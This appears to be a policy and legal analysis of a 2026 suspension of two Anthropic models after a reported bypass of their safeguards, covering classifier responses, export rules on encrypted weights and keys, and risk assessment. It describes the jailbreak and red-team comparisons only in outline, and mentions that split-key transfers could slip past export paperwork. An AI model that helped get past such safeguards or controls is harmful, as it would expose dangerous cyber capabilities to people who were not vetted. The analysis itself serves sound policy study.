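Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why checking direct users would not have been enough. A foreign employee might reach Fable through a company's internal software or an automated agent that queries it. In those cases, the credential identifies the company's account but not the employee.

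The license exemption that restored Mythos 5 on June 26 covered the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could enforce this rule because its records showed which organization each account belonged to. A developer can test whether it can cut off one group of users without cutting off everyone. If the credentials don't record what distinguishes the group, the developer will have to shut down the whole service to cut that group off.

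The bypass was real, but Anthropic also found that weaker models could produce the same results as Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. An attacker could get the same results from Kimi, so blocking this technique did not by itself justify the added false positives. The classifier may still have been worth adding to get the models back online, and it might stop a more dangerous variation of the technique that nobody had yet tried.

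The government withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### One model under two names

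The order treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, and there is a good argument for doing so. The two models share weights, so a successful bypass of Fable's safeguards can give a member of the public the same capabilities as a vetted Mythos user. An official who has just learned of a bypass can't know how much more the technique will unlock.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless presents the government's case that, if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This seems reasonable for a few days, but it is a much weaker defense of an 18-day suspension, because comparing the reported results with those of other models takes hours, and Anthropic had already made a first comparison when it announced the shutdown.

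The other view is that Fable and Mythos are two products with different risks. When Anthropic ran its cyber tests with Fable's safeguards on and the fallback model off, Fable made no progress on any of them. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they show what an ordinary user would get. The separate red-team results are better evidence of what a determined attacker could get. But the Amazon report did not show an attacker getting Mythos's special abilities from Fable.

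Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne. His view is useful because most of the published evidence against the order came from Anthropic, which was losing sales while the models were offline.

The comparison with weaker models doesn't show whether the bypass gave access to the locked capability. It used the flaws in Amazon's report, which were fairly simple, and any capable model can solve an easy problem. To find out, a tester would have to use the bypass on tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models can't, such as difficult browser exploits. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published account describes only the comparison on the simpler flaws.

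The evidence so far supports the two-product view for people with ordinary accounts and the one-model view for anyone who steals the weights. Amazon's report concerned an ordinary account, so the order was too broad for the evidence behind it. However, if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, an order covering only the name "Mythos" would have made little sense.

The partial exemption on June 26 cleared the model with fewer safeguards and left the safer one offline. Officials may have trusted a list of approved organizations more than they trusted classifiers. But the public lost a product with strong safeguards because of results that people could still get from several products without those safeguards.

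### Encrypted files and their keys in US export law

American export rules already distinguish between an encrypted file and its key. Under section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, administers, sending encrypted technology or software abroad does not count as an export if it meets four conditions:

- The material is unclassified.
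- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody else gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country on a restricted list, which includes China.

Access to a properly encrypted file doesn't count as receiving the technology in it. But under section 734.19, anyone who knowingly hands over a decryption key that would release the technology needs the same kind of authorization as they would to hand over the technology itself. A developer whose weights needed an export license could therefore store a properly encrypted copy in Norway without one, but might need one to email the key to a Norwegian engineer.

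This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a thief with only the encrypted file still has to get the key. But the rule covers files being sent or stored, and doesn't clearly protect a developer who decrypts the weights on a server in Norway to run the model. A readable copy then exists abroad, even if no Norwegian has seen it.

The text doesn't address whether sending one share of a split key abroad needs authorization. One share of a 3-of-5 key releases nothing, so sending it might not, while sending the third share to the same group probably would. If the developer sends one share to each of three employees at a foreign company, the paperwork may show three harmless transfers even though the company can now reconstruct the key.

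A separate part of section 734.19 covers software license keys, the codes that let a customer use or renew a product. *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys* (Galbraith and Weinberg, 2025) explains that such a key has the same classification as the product it opens. But a note in the BIS text excludes keys that unlock "dormant functionality in an item", which describes a capability lock in published weights fairly well, so the license-key rule may not cover the key to such a lock. The government might still have a way to control that key, because under the same note new features may change how the rules classify the product.

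The June order extended beyond keys and files to remote access by Anthropic's foreign customers, who received answers to their requests but never the weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated this access as a controlled release, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user gets no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests at least some lawmakers thought the agency lacked that power.

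A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found the legal basis doubtful, partly because the letter didn't identify any controlled items that the models would help someone make. The government can answer that an outsider who can use a model to write exploits may not care about owning it. But existing law distinguished between use and possession, and many cloud companies had relied on that distinction.

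The rule that would apply most directly to weights is the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control on the weights of the largest closed models. The current administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but Pillsbury, a law firm, advises exporters that it is still legally in effect. A developer that encrypts its weights before sending them abroad has therefore prepared for a requirement that the government could still enforce.

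### Assessing a model with or without its safeguards

Some AI laws first classify models by how much computation was used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26. Fable and Mythos have the same training computation, and adding a classifier doesn't reduce it, so a developer can't avoid these laws by putting a large model behind a gate and giving it a milder name.

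California's law does take safeguards into account at a later step. Large developers must publish how they assess dangerous capabilities, how they reduce the risks, and how they review whether those measures are adequate before deployment. So a model enters the process because of its dangerous capabilities, and its safeguards help determine whether the developer should release it.

The laboratories' policies mostly work the same way. Google DeepMind sets its warning levels by what a model could do without mitigations, then assesses whether the mitigations are sufficient. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold where they presented significant risks, and that its new safeguards were robust enough for a general release. Three days later, it described Fable's risks as comparable to those of models already on the market. The two statements are consistent because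 the first is about the weights and the second is about the service.

Using the wrong assessment for a decision causes problems. A developer should test the service with its safeguards on, under attack, when deciding whether to sell ordinary accounts, and test the model with its safeguards off when deciding how well to guard the weights.

A capability lock in published weights needs the stricter assessment from the start. The developer should test the unlocked model and decide whether it would be willing to publish that version, because a single leaked key could give anyone with the weights the unlocked model.
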